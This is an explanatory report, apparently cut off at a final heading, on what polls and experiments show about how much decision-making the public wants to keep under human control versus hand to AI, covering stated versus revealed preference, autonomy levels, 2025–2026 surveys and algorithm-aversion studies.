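# What people say about human control of AI, and which decisions they hand over

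## What polls and behaviour each measure

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns which decisions people keep for themselves and which they let AI systems make. Researchers can study what the public wants by asking people or by watching what they do. The results appear to conflict, even within one survey from the summer of 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which announced the survey's results, reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

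If 72 in 100 adults have used AI, and at least 90 in 100 do not endorse an AI making the final decision on parole, then at least 62 in 100 belong to both groups, or about six in every seven users. Whether these people are being inconsistent depends on what each number measures.

### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would do when the answer has no consequences for them. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices, made with real consequences, suggest they want. Nobody observes either kind directly. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* distinguishes them by whether the person is really making the choice at that moment, which is true only of revealed preferences. The 72% doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it comes from people's own reports of what they have done and not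 from a record of them doing it.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version of the rule, in which X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. By this rule, an employee who drafts reports with a chatbot reveals a preference for the chatbot over drafting alone only if she could have drafted alone. Nearly a third of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said that their job requires AI, so their use of it may reveal little more than a preference for keeping the job.

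Choices also depend on beliefs, which is one of the main philosophical objections to inferring preferences directly from behaviour. Suppose a man lets software buy his groceries. He may want it to do the choosing, or he may believe that returning a bad purchase is easy. His behaviour looks the same either way, but what we should expect him to do once returns become hard depends on which explanation is right.

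Behaviour also depends on defaults. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after starting work. When the companies enrolled everybody and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. Employees could join or stay out under either rule, so a large share of them evidently accepted whichever default they were given. For the same reason, the number of people who leave an AI feature on when it came switched on is weak evidence of what they want.

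Polls are also weak evidence because respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly or by giving the answer that sounds responsible. The difference between people's answers about an imagined choice and their behaviour when the same choice is real is called hypothetical bias. But asking has an advantage when people have preferences over alternatives they can never choose between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of winning a particular lottery prize and particular configurations of Paradise. For any one individual, the division of authority between humans and AI across a whole society is rather like this. No individual chooses it, so no individual's purchases would reveal a preference for it, but pollsters can at least ask about it directly.

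### Reliance, delegation and oversight

"Using AI" covers several kinds of behaviour. One is reliance, which means letting an AI system's output change a decision that one still makes oneself. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) presents a May 2026 poll in which more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. This is reliance, perhaps careless reliance, because the person still took the action.

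*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. For example, a doctor might read 100 scans, then see an AI system's reading of each and find that they agree on 80. If she adopts the AI's reading on 5 of the other 20, her reliance is 5/20, or 0.25, even though her final reading matches the AI's on 85 of the 100 scans. Counting agreement alone would overstate her reliance. For numerical estimates, psychologists often use weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

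*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the research on trust and reliance, treating trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, so a poll that finds low trust and a usage record that shows heavy reliance can both be accurate for the same people.

Delegation means handing a decision to an AI system, with or without the power to check or reverse it. Experimenters can measure people's reluctance to delegate with the control premium, which is the expected money a person gives up to make a decision personally. Human oversight is a person's power to review, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Delegation and oversight have become more pressing issues with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a person, such as writing software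 or buying goods.

### Four steps of handing over

Engineers have been grading automation for decades. The short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) starts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment at a distance, and runs through to the levels that regulators and carmakers use for automated driving. For comparing polls with behaviour, four steps are enough:

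1. AI advises. A woman asks a chatbot about a rash and then decides for herself whether to see a doctor. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from April of that year, 30% of respondents had used AI for health advice.
2. AI acts after approval. An agent finds free times at the dentist's and waits for its user's go-ahead before booking one.
3. AI acts while a person can stop it. A home system adjusts the heating through the day, and anyone in the house can overrule it at the thermostat.
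4. AI decides without review. An email provider's filter discards a message before it reaches even the spam folder, and nobody looks at it.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses a very similar ladder. It runs from pure assistance, through systems that need a human's confirmation and systems whose decisions a human can later correct or override, to systems with the human out of the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Even the observer has an emergency off-switch, so on the four-step ladder that level counts as AI acting while a person can stop it. It becomes decision without review if nobody is watching or nobody could reach the switch in time.

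Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple job. So greater use of capable AI does not by itself show that people have handed over more authority, because that also depends on how the products they use divide authority between user and agent.

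Approval is the hardest of the four steps to classify. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how they would want it to handle everyday tasks. They distinguish execution (how much of the work the AI does) from authority (whether a human can still approve, review or override). One respondent wanted an agent to coordinate available times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". That person would delegate the execution but keep the decision. However, a logged approval does not establish who really decided. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where users who have stopped paying attention approve actions without care, and a person who approves two hundred actions a day unread has effectively delegated those decisions. Even attentive users can be influenced. *Right Advice, Wrong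 Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, although they kept the final say.

### How an answer and a behaviour can differ without contradiction

A poll answer and a behaviour contradict each other only if both concern the same choice, and often they concern different steps. In a YouGov poll, 68% of Americans said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without reviewing each action. Someone who gave that answer can ask a chatbot for recipes every evening without contradicting it, because a recipe is advice. They would contradict it if they let an agent order the ingredients without checking the order.

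The poll answer and the behaviour may also differ in who hands over the decision: me, my employer or the state. I can dismiss an agent that I chose for my own errands, but I have much less say over one that my employer installs, and even less over one that a government agency uses on me.

Or the difference may lie in whether the result affects only the person deciding or everyone. A person can be relaxed about the risk of a bad hotel room and still think it wrong to risk a stranger's liberty. Consistent with this explanation, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people may be particularly reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions.

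A woman might let an AI agent book her travel and tell a pollster that AI should never decide parole. Her bookings are poor evidence about what she would accept in a parole system, because the two cases differ in three ways. She gives the agent a $600 budget and has 24 hours to cancel the flight it buys, while the parole AI decides without review. She chose to hand over the booking herself, but the state hands over the parole decision. If her flight connection is too tight, she is the one who suffers, whereas the consequences of a parole decision fall on a prisoner and on the people that prisoner might harm.

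It helps to change one feature at a time. If the AI only gave the parole board an estimate of risk, she might drop her objection; in the Rutgers survey, 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions but not make the final call. If her employer imposed the booking agent on her and blocked cancellations, she might well object to the same software she happily uses on holiday. Her answer and her behaviour would conflict only if all three features matched. For example, she might tell the pollster that she would never let an agent book her a flight without her approval, then let one do so the following week. In that case, either her answer was a bad guide to her behaviour or she changed her mind in between.

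There is some evidence that individuals want AI to do more in some areas of life than in others. Wheeler and colleagues had each respondent rate one task from each of nine areas, on a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (it should do all of it). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. Everyone rated a task in both areas, so the gap cannot come from different people answering. The tasks were hypothetical, though, so the ratings are stated preferences, and the respondents were unusually familiar with AI.

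With three differences to appeal to, one can explain away nearly any mismatch between answers and behaviour after the fact. The explanation is useful only if it predicts that the gap will shrink when researchers ask about the same step, decider and affected people as the behaviour involves. If a large gap remained, some of the conflict would be real.

### Cohen's d

Experiments on people's responses to AI use many scales, so researchers often convert the results into a common unit called Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around their group's average.

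Suppose one group reads advice attributed to a human and gives an average rating of 6 out of 10 for willingness to follow it. A second group reads the same advice attributed to an algorithm and gives an average rating of 5. If the standard deviation in both groups is 2, then d = (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5. If it is 4, the same one-point gap gives a d of only 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The groups still overlap heavily when d is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time.

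The statistic d does not measure how high or low the averages are. Averages of 6 and 5 can give the same d as averages of 2 and 1, although the first pair of groups is fairly willing to follow the advice and the second is not. An experiment can therefore find a sizeable preference for humans among people who would mostly use the algorithm anyway.

### What "accepting" a lasting arrangement could mean

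A lasting arrangement is a settled division of authority between humans and AI that covers many domains and is hard to reverse. Predicting whether people would accept one requires defining acceptance, which could mean at least three things.

People might accept the arrangement by voting for it, in a referendum or by electing a party that proposes it. Polls seem closest to this, because a poll answer, like a single ballot, hardly changes what happens to the person who gives it, and both prompt people to think about a rule for everyone. People might instead accept the arrangement by using it, and records of behaviour are the natural evidence for that, so long as the users had an alternative. Or they might merely not resist, meaning that they do not protest, opt out or punish the politicians responsible. Automatic enrolment in retirement saving is rather good evidence that most people will stay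 in an arrangement that someone else has set up for them, at least while it does them no obvious harm, though it is weak evidence that those employees wanted to save.

A person's vote on an AI system, use of it and complaints about it can give different impressions of whether they accept it. A man might vote against letting AI decide benefit claims, yet file his own claim through the AI system because the office has closed, and never complain. A forecast that the public will accept such a system would correctly predict his conduct but not his vote. Almost all the behaviour researchers can observe today also comes from people who can still close the app or cancel the agent, and their willingness to use AI on those terms may not carry over to an arrangement they could not leave.

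## Surveys: how large the majorities for human control are

Pollsters mostly ask people about human control of AI in general, AI decisions that affect them personally, and tasks they might hand over to AI. They can also ask about arrangements that do not exist yet, including ones that nobody could leave. About eight in ten Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, and fewer than one in ten would let an AI decide alone who gets a loan or a job. Americans are much more divided about handing over everyday tasks.

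### Control of AI in general

The best single figure comes from the AP-NORC Center, run jointly by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, it interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, whose members NORC selects at random instead of accepting volunteers. Respondents rated how important several aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. The parties differed more on pace, with 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

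Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important to ensure human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. So respondents distinguished between aims, at least to some extent, rather than calling every worthy-sounding one important. But they did not have to trade one aim against another. Most also rated economic growth as highly important, and the results don't show whether people who want both growth and human control would put growth or control first if the two conflicted.

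"Human control" can also mean many things. A truck driver the Associated Press interviewed for the story brought up *The Terminator*. If many respondents had killer robots in mind, their answers have little bearing on whether a bank may use AI to approve loans. A person who wants AI under human control could accept any of the first three steps on the four-step ladder from advice to decision without review.

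Majorities also favor human control over particular powers of the state. In Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60% opposed AI having a role in decisions on how to govern the country, and in Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision on lethal force.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults from its randomly recruited panel in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% were not sure.

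The 61% are people who want more control than they think they have, but the figure doesn't measure how much control they want. Since 57% thought they had little or none, some people who want more could be satisfied with very little. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day activities, so at least 34% must have wanted more control while also being willing to accept some assistance. For example, a person might want help from a chatbot and also want to be able to remove one they didn't ask for from their email.

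### Decisions about the respondent

The Rutgers survey has the most direct questions about decisions that institutions make about people. Its researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. They used a nonprobability sample, for which a market research company filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and then reweighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can correct for having too few older or rural people in the sample. But people who sign up for online surveys may also be more comfortable with software than other people, and weighting may not correct for that, in which case the results would understate resistance to AI.

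The questions covered hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Very few respondents would let AI make the final decision unsupervised in any of these cases, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement at all. Some would let AI assist but not make the final decision: 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. So for hiring and parole, the most common answer was to exclude AI entirely, which is a stronger demand than human oversight.

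People respond very differently when asked about medical scans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, conducted by random dialling in March 2026. The pollsters asked whose information respondents would prefer to rely on if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Of the respondents, 81% preferred a combination of AI and human information, 14% preferred to rely solely on a human, and 3% solely on the AI.

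This question is valuable because it rules out, by assumption, the most obvious reason for wanting a human, that the human might be better. But a patient who asks for both readings may simply want fewer missed tumours, even with some extra false alarms, rather than human control. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in every 100 and a radiologist misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 tumour in 200. The question is also about where the information comes from, and doesn't specify who has the last word. If the radiologist could overrule the AI, the pair might do worse than the AI alone.

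The 14% who chose a human alone are easier to interpret. They turned down a reader assumed to be more accurate. This is algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as good. It was more common in households with incomes below $50,000 (20%) than in richer ones (10% or less). No more than 4% of any generation supported the AI alone.

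Results can look different when a survey leaves out the combined option. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding. If Quinnipiac had forced its respondents to choose one or the other, and three-quarters of the 81% who chose the combined option had picked the human, then 75% would have "preferred humans", although only 14% objected to involving the AI.

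Kaiser and colleagues also varied what they told respondents about the decision-makers. Some respondents read nothing, some read a brief account of the human's expertise, some read about the data behind the algorithm, and some read both. Information about the human raised the majority for humans by three percentage points. Information about the algorithm cut it by eleven, and both together cut it by eight, the sum of the separate effects. One explanation is that people already assume a human decision-maker has relevant expertise, so reading about it changes little, but have no clear idea what an algorithm's decision is based on.

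The preference for humans also depended on past experience. Among people who reported good experiences with algorithms, it reversed once they had read about the algorithm's data. In an earlier pilot, *Do people like algorithms?*, two of the same researchers, Sunstein and Reisch, found that respondents given no information were about equally divided. They called those findings highly preliminary, and the later national samples deserve more weight, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat any one majority as fixed.

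In healthcare, much depends on who decides to use the AI. People can consult one about a rash on their own initiative and still object to a clinic doing so without telling them. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 which statement was closer to their own view, 63% chose the one about wanting more say over whether AI is used in their healthcare, and 21% chose the one about being comfortable with the say they had. Half of the chatbot users in that survey, or about a quarter of all adults, used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 29% of chatbot users used them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

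Being told when AI is used seems to be a large part of what people want. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI is making a diagnosis, and 56% thought so even about scheduling an appointment. Rutgers found that 76% or 77%, depending on the use, favoured disclosure when AI evaluates workers, job applicants or students, or makes decisions about customers. Disclosure is a much weaker requirement than control, since a patient who knows about the AI may still have no way to refuse it.

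At work, the size of the majority for human control depends on how the question describes the AI's role. Quinnipiac found that 80% of respondents were unwilling to work under an AI boss, a program that would assign their tasks and set their schedule. In YouGov's late June 2026 poll of 1,126 adult citizens from its opt-in panel, only 31% of workers said they definitely would not let AI do those two things. Some of this gap comes from the answer scales, because the 31% excludes workers who said "probably not". But people may also dislike the idea of an AI boss more than the things it would do. Workers in the YouGov poll were more resistant when the stakes were higher: 42% would definitely not let AI evaluate their performance, 49% would definitely not let it decide on a raise or promotion, and 61% would definitely not let it decide on layoffs.

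### Tasks the respondent might hand over

Support for keeping humans in charge is weakest when people consider their own chores. In a survey covering 45 tasks, Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Of all the ratings, 16% were for none of the task, 15% were for all of it, and 69% were in between.

The averages for each area of life hide some disagreement. Communication had the largest share of answers handing everything to the AI, at 25%, and mental health and emotional support had the largest share handing over nothing, at 32%. Personal finance was above average on both measures, with 19% of answers handing over nothing and 17% handing over everything. Any single default for financial agents would therefore displease many people.

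People are more cautious when nobody checks the AI. When YouGov asked about tasks AI would do without human review or oversight, 65% would definitely not let it fly a passenger plane they were on, 57% would not let it drive them and their family on the highway, and 55% would not let it represent them in a legal dispute. The most acceptable tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering the respondent's calls and messages, but only 28% said they definitely or probably would let AI do these.

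Letting AI decide whether the respondent gets a mortgage or loan came next on YouGov's list, with 25%. In the Rutgers survey, however, fewer than 10% would allow AI the final call on loans. The surveys took place in the same summer, and both specified that no human would supervise. The most likely reason for the difference is that Rutgers' respondents could choose to let AI assist. Someone who would tolerate an automated loan decision but would prefer a human could say "probably" to YouGov and pick assistance in the Rutgers survey. If so, many of the people who accepted full delegation in YouGov's survey would prefer to have a human involved, and some of those who rejected it in the Rutgers survey would tolerate it.

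Even when people only want advice, they want a different kind from AI than from human experts. *Autonomy or Guidance*, a study by Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov, compared what people want from each when they seek advice on health and finance. According to a blog post about the study, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, people preferred a human expert to give them the options plus a recommendation, but preferred an AI to give them only the options. Wiesenfeld and Nov infer that people assign different roles to the two kinds of adviser, though they also point out that many people use AI agents that make decisions for them.

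### Involvement or refusal

Most people who want human control still accept some use of AI. When Kennedy and colleagues asked people how much help from AI they would accept with daily activities, 60% said "a little", 13% "a lot" and 27% none. Majorities also supported at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%) and identifying suspects in a crime (61%), but no more than about a third wanted AI to play a big role in any area. Some areas had no majority for even a small role, including advising people about God, where 73% said AI should have no role.

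Wheeler and colleagues found the same preference for sharing when they asked about trust. On average, respondents trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43 on a five-point scale) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and more than an AI agent alone (3.02). In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants who had formed an impression of some AI advisers considered using them for new tasks, and more of them opted out as the role gave the AI more autonomy.

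It is less certain that people insist on having the final say. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that their respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or final authority, and they quote people who wanted this. But when describing how the AI should do the task, respondents explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers that were coded. They asked the AI to help or suggest in 66% of answers and simply to carry out the task in 48%, including about a quarter in which they asked for both. For appointment scheduling, they asked the AI to carry out the task in 77% of answers.

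People may well not mention oversight of everyday tasks because they take it for granted, just as nobody tells a travel agent that they reserve the right to look at the ticket. But if so, their demand for it is mostly inferred from silence. The evidence is much firmer for hiring and parole, because Rutgers asked directly about the final decision. In those areas, about half of respondents went further and would not accept AI even as an assistant.

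### Whether only non-users want control

Most people who use AI also favor human control in general, so the majorities should not disappear as more people try it. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 49% of adults did not use chatbots. Even if all of these non-users were among the 80% who told AP-NORC that human control was highly important, the other 31 percentage points would have to come from the 51% who do use chatbots. So at least three in five users must hold the same view, if the two samples are comparable.

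A similar calculation is possible within the Rutgers survey alone, where 27% of adults used AI every day and fewer than 10% would let it make the final decision on a loan. Even if everyone in the second group were a daily user, they would make up at most 37% of daily users, so at least 63% of daily users did not endorse letting AI decide. Daily users were also about as likely as everyone else to be worried about AI (48% compared with 50%).

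People who are more familiar with AI also tend to want more control over it. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that AI experts, like the public, largely want more control over how AI is used in their lives, and unfamiliarity with AI can hardly explain the experts' view. In the 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 46% of people with postgraduate degrees said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of people with a high school education or less. The postgraduates were also more likely to want greater control (69% compared with 51%). Most of that gap came from people who were not sure, who made up 16% of the postgraduates and 31% of the less educated group. Similar shares of the two groups were content with the control they had (15% and 17%).

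Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares views on regulation by how often people had used AI in the past month. In its probability-based survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users is within sampling error for groups of this size. There was also a seven-point gap in the spring, so heavy users may really be a little less keen on regulation, although both gaps come mostly from the same people. Heavy users still favour more regulation by a wide margin.

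However, the objection is strong when the question is about handing over particular tasks. YouGov compared people who use AI tools at least daily with people who never use them. The figures below are the shares of each group who would definitely or probably let AI do each task.

| Task | Asked of | Use AI daily | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase, without oversight | All adults | 52% | 8% |
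| Choose the news or information they see each day | All adults | 47% | 4% |
| Monitor their child's phone and messages | Parents | 71% | 17% |
| Teach or tutor their child in core subjects | Parents | 69% | 14% |
| Assign their daily tasks and set their schedule | Workers | 69% | 14% |
| Evaluate their job performance | Workers | 59% | 8% |
| Monitor their productivity and report to their manager | Workers | 55% | 18% |

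Some of these groups must be small, given a total sample of 1,126, so a ten-point gap would mean little, but these gaps range from 37 to 55 points. They are just as large for being managed by AI as for using it, so daily users are more willing to let AI manage them as well as do tasks for them.

If using AI makes people more willing to delegate, opposition to handing over tasks will shrink as more people become daily users. But if the people who became users first were already more willing, opposition need not shrink much, because later users will be more reluctant. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a given task wanted more automation of it, by 0.16 points on the 0-to-4 scale, after adjusting for trust, expected savings and many other factors. How often they used AI overall made no detectable difference.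 This fits the idea that using AI for a particular task makes people more willing to delegate it, though people may also have chosen to try AI on the tasks they were happiest to give up.

Support for human control in general shows no sign yet of such a decline. The share of adults using chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in early 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and the share wanting more control over AI in their lives rose six points between 2024 and 2025. Users seem to become more willing to give AI tasks, but not to give up their say over it.

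### Answers without a price

None of these respondents had to give anything up to have a human involved. In a real clinic, having a radiologist read a scan as well as an AI takes up the radiologist's time, so the patient might face a higher bill or a longer wait. Some of the 81% who chose the combination in Quinnipiac's poll would presumably choose the AI alone if the radiologist's reading took another three weeks, and some would wait three months, but the poll cannot distinguish the two groups.

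Asking people what they would pay does not help much if they never have to pay it. Wheeler and colleagues asked people what they would pay for an AI to do each task. The median answer was a one-time payment of $10, and 29% of the answers were zero, but the highest was $200,000. These prices were also for the AI's work, not for human oversight of it. To learn what oversight is worth to people, a researcher would have to offer them a cheaper agent that acts alone and a more expensive one that waits for approval, then charge them for the one they choose. Without that, hypothetical bias could inflate the majorities for human control by a little or a lot.

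The AI in the question is also hypothetical. Quinnipiac told people to suppose that the tool had been proven more accurate, but only 21% of the same sample thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, so many may have answered about the AI they know. Most of the other surveys don't specify how well the AI performs, and respondents often have low expectations. In YouGov's poll, for example, 49% of workers thought AI definitely could not do their job as well as they can.

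This matters for prediction because people can refuse the same thing for different reasons. One person might refuse to board a plane with an AI pilot because he thinks it would crash, and another because he thinks a person should be answerable for the passengers' lives. Ten years of excellent safety records would probably persuade the first but might not persuade the second, and YouGov's 65% would include both. Kaiser and colleagues produced an eleven-point shift with a few words about an algorithm's data, which suggests that some opposition is of the first kind. The shift is only a rough guide to how much, because describing an algorithm's data doesn't show that the algorithm performs better.

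## Experiments on taking advice from algorithms

Since the 1990s, psychologists have asked people to estimate or forecast something with a known answer, offered them help from a person or an algorithm, and rewarded them for accuracy. Ignoring good advice can therefore cost participants money, unlike in a poll. Most people will use an algorithm at first, so the results do not support the idea that people dislike algorithms in general. They become less willing after watching it make mistakes, and more willing again if they can adjust its output, even slightly. Almost all of this evidence predates chatbots, and the algorithm was usually a statistical formula or an average of other people's guesses.

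### First estimate, advice, revised estimate

In a typical experiment, a participant looks at a photograph of a man and guesses his weight. The researchers then show her an estimate of 163 pounds. They tell a random half of the participants that it comes from an algorithm and the other half that it comes from people. She can then revise her guess, and if her final answer is accurate, she enters a draw for $10. Everyone sees the same estimate, so any difference between the two groups beyond chance must come from what they were told about its source.

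Researchers measure the influence of the advice with this formula:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the participant first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and ended at 152, her weight on advice is (152 − 143)/(163 − 143) = 9/20, or 0.45. If she had ended at 149, it would be 6/20, or 0.30. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Researchers usually score overshooting the advice as 1 and moving away from it as 0.

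People also underuse advice from other people. Someone who hears one randomly chosen person's guess would generally be most accurate if she averaged it with her own, giving it a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward it. So a weight of 0.35 on an algorithm's advice is evidence of algorithm aversion only if people would have given the same advice more weight coming from a human.

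### More weight for the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran the photograph experiment with 202 people. Those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30 (d = 0.42). The man weighed 164 pounds, so the participant who started at 143 would have finished 12 pounds off in the first case and 15 in the second.

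The gap was similar when the task was less mathematical. When forecasting where songs would place in the next *Billboard* chart, participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.37 and people's advice 0.21. When guessing how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a potential date, they gave 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the dating result, and the average prediction was that people's advice would get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

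In all three experiments, participants learned that the human advice combined the guesses of several people. In another experiment, the human adviser was a single participant, and 39 of the 52 people who could choose their adviser chose the algorithm. Trusting a formula over one random stranger is sensible, so the first three experiments are better evidence that the label itself matters.

However, none of the four tested an algorithm against a professional, while the human alternative in polls is usually someone like a radiologist, a manager or a parole board. Logg and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's.

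People can also prefer algorithms to humans and still underuse them. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one of those people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, about a third of the ideal (close to 1), and the person's advice a weight of 0.24, about half of the ideal (0.5).

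The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues offered 403 people a bonus for accurately estimating a US state's rank by number of departing air passengers, and let them choose whose estimate would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

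Experts also relied less on the algorithm. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals on the photograph task and three forecasts, about Tesla's deliveries, sanctions for cyberattacks and Brexit. As in earlier experiments, the online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. With algorithmic advice, the online participants made more accurate forecasts than the professionals did.

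There were only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened. The finding that the professionals gave the advice little weight is more reliable, and it matters for predicting how institutions will use AI. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system that only advises, the system's effect depends on how much weight doctors give its advice.

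### After seeing an algorithm err

Participants in those experiments never found out how accurate their advisers were. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people do find out. In their first study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile of their class, from information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model could also forecast the applicants' percentiles from the same information.

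The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Over 15 practice rounds, one group saw the model's forecasts and the true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, and they could not mix the two. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

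A later study used the air passenger task with 1,036 people online, each of whom made a single paid forecast. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people in each group who chose the model:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model, business school task | Chose the model, air passenger task |
|---|---|---|
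| Neither perform | 65% | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model perform cut the share of participants who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the business school task and 14 in the air passenger task, even though the model forecast more accurately in both. Among participants who saw both the model's performance and their own, the model's average practice error was 23 percentiles in the first task, compared with 27 for the participants, and about 4 ranks in the second, compared with about 8.

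Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model outperform the human. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants who chose their own forecasts over the model's gave up, on average, a sizable share of their potential bonus. In the first study, the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. In the air passenger study, the averages were 49 cents and 30 cents. These choices reveal people's preferences, but only when very small sums are at stake.

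One explanation is that people are quicker to learn from a model's mistakes than from a human's. Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing the worse human forecasts did not consistently lower their confidence in the human. Part of the fall may have been disappointment. People who had seen neither perform expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also overrated themselves, expecting to get 17 when people got about 2. Those who saw both perform lowered both expectations by about half.

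Dietvorst and colleagues found that every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This is evidence against the idea that people stick with a human because a human might get it exactly right. Dietvorst returned to a similar idea in later work with Soaham Bharti. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, that work suggests people will risk some very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, especially when the outcome is uncertain. If so, some of what looks like dislike of algorithms is a willingness to take that risk.

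### Permission to adjust

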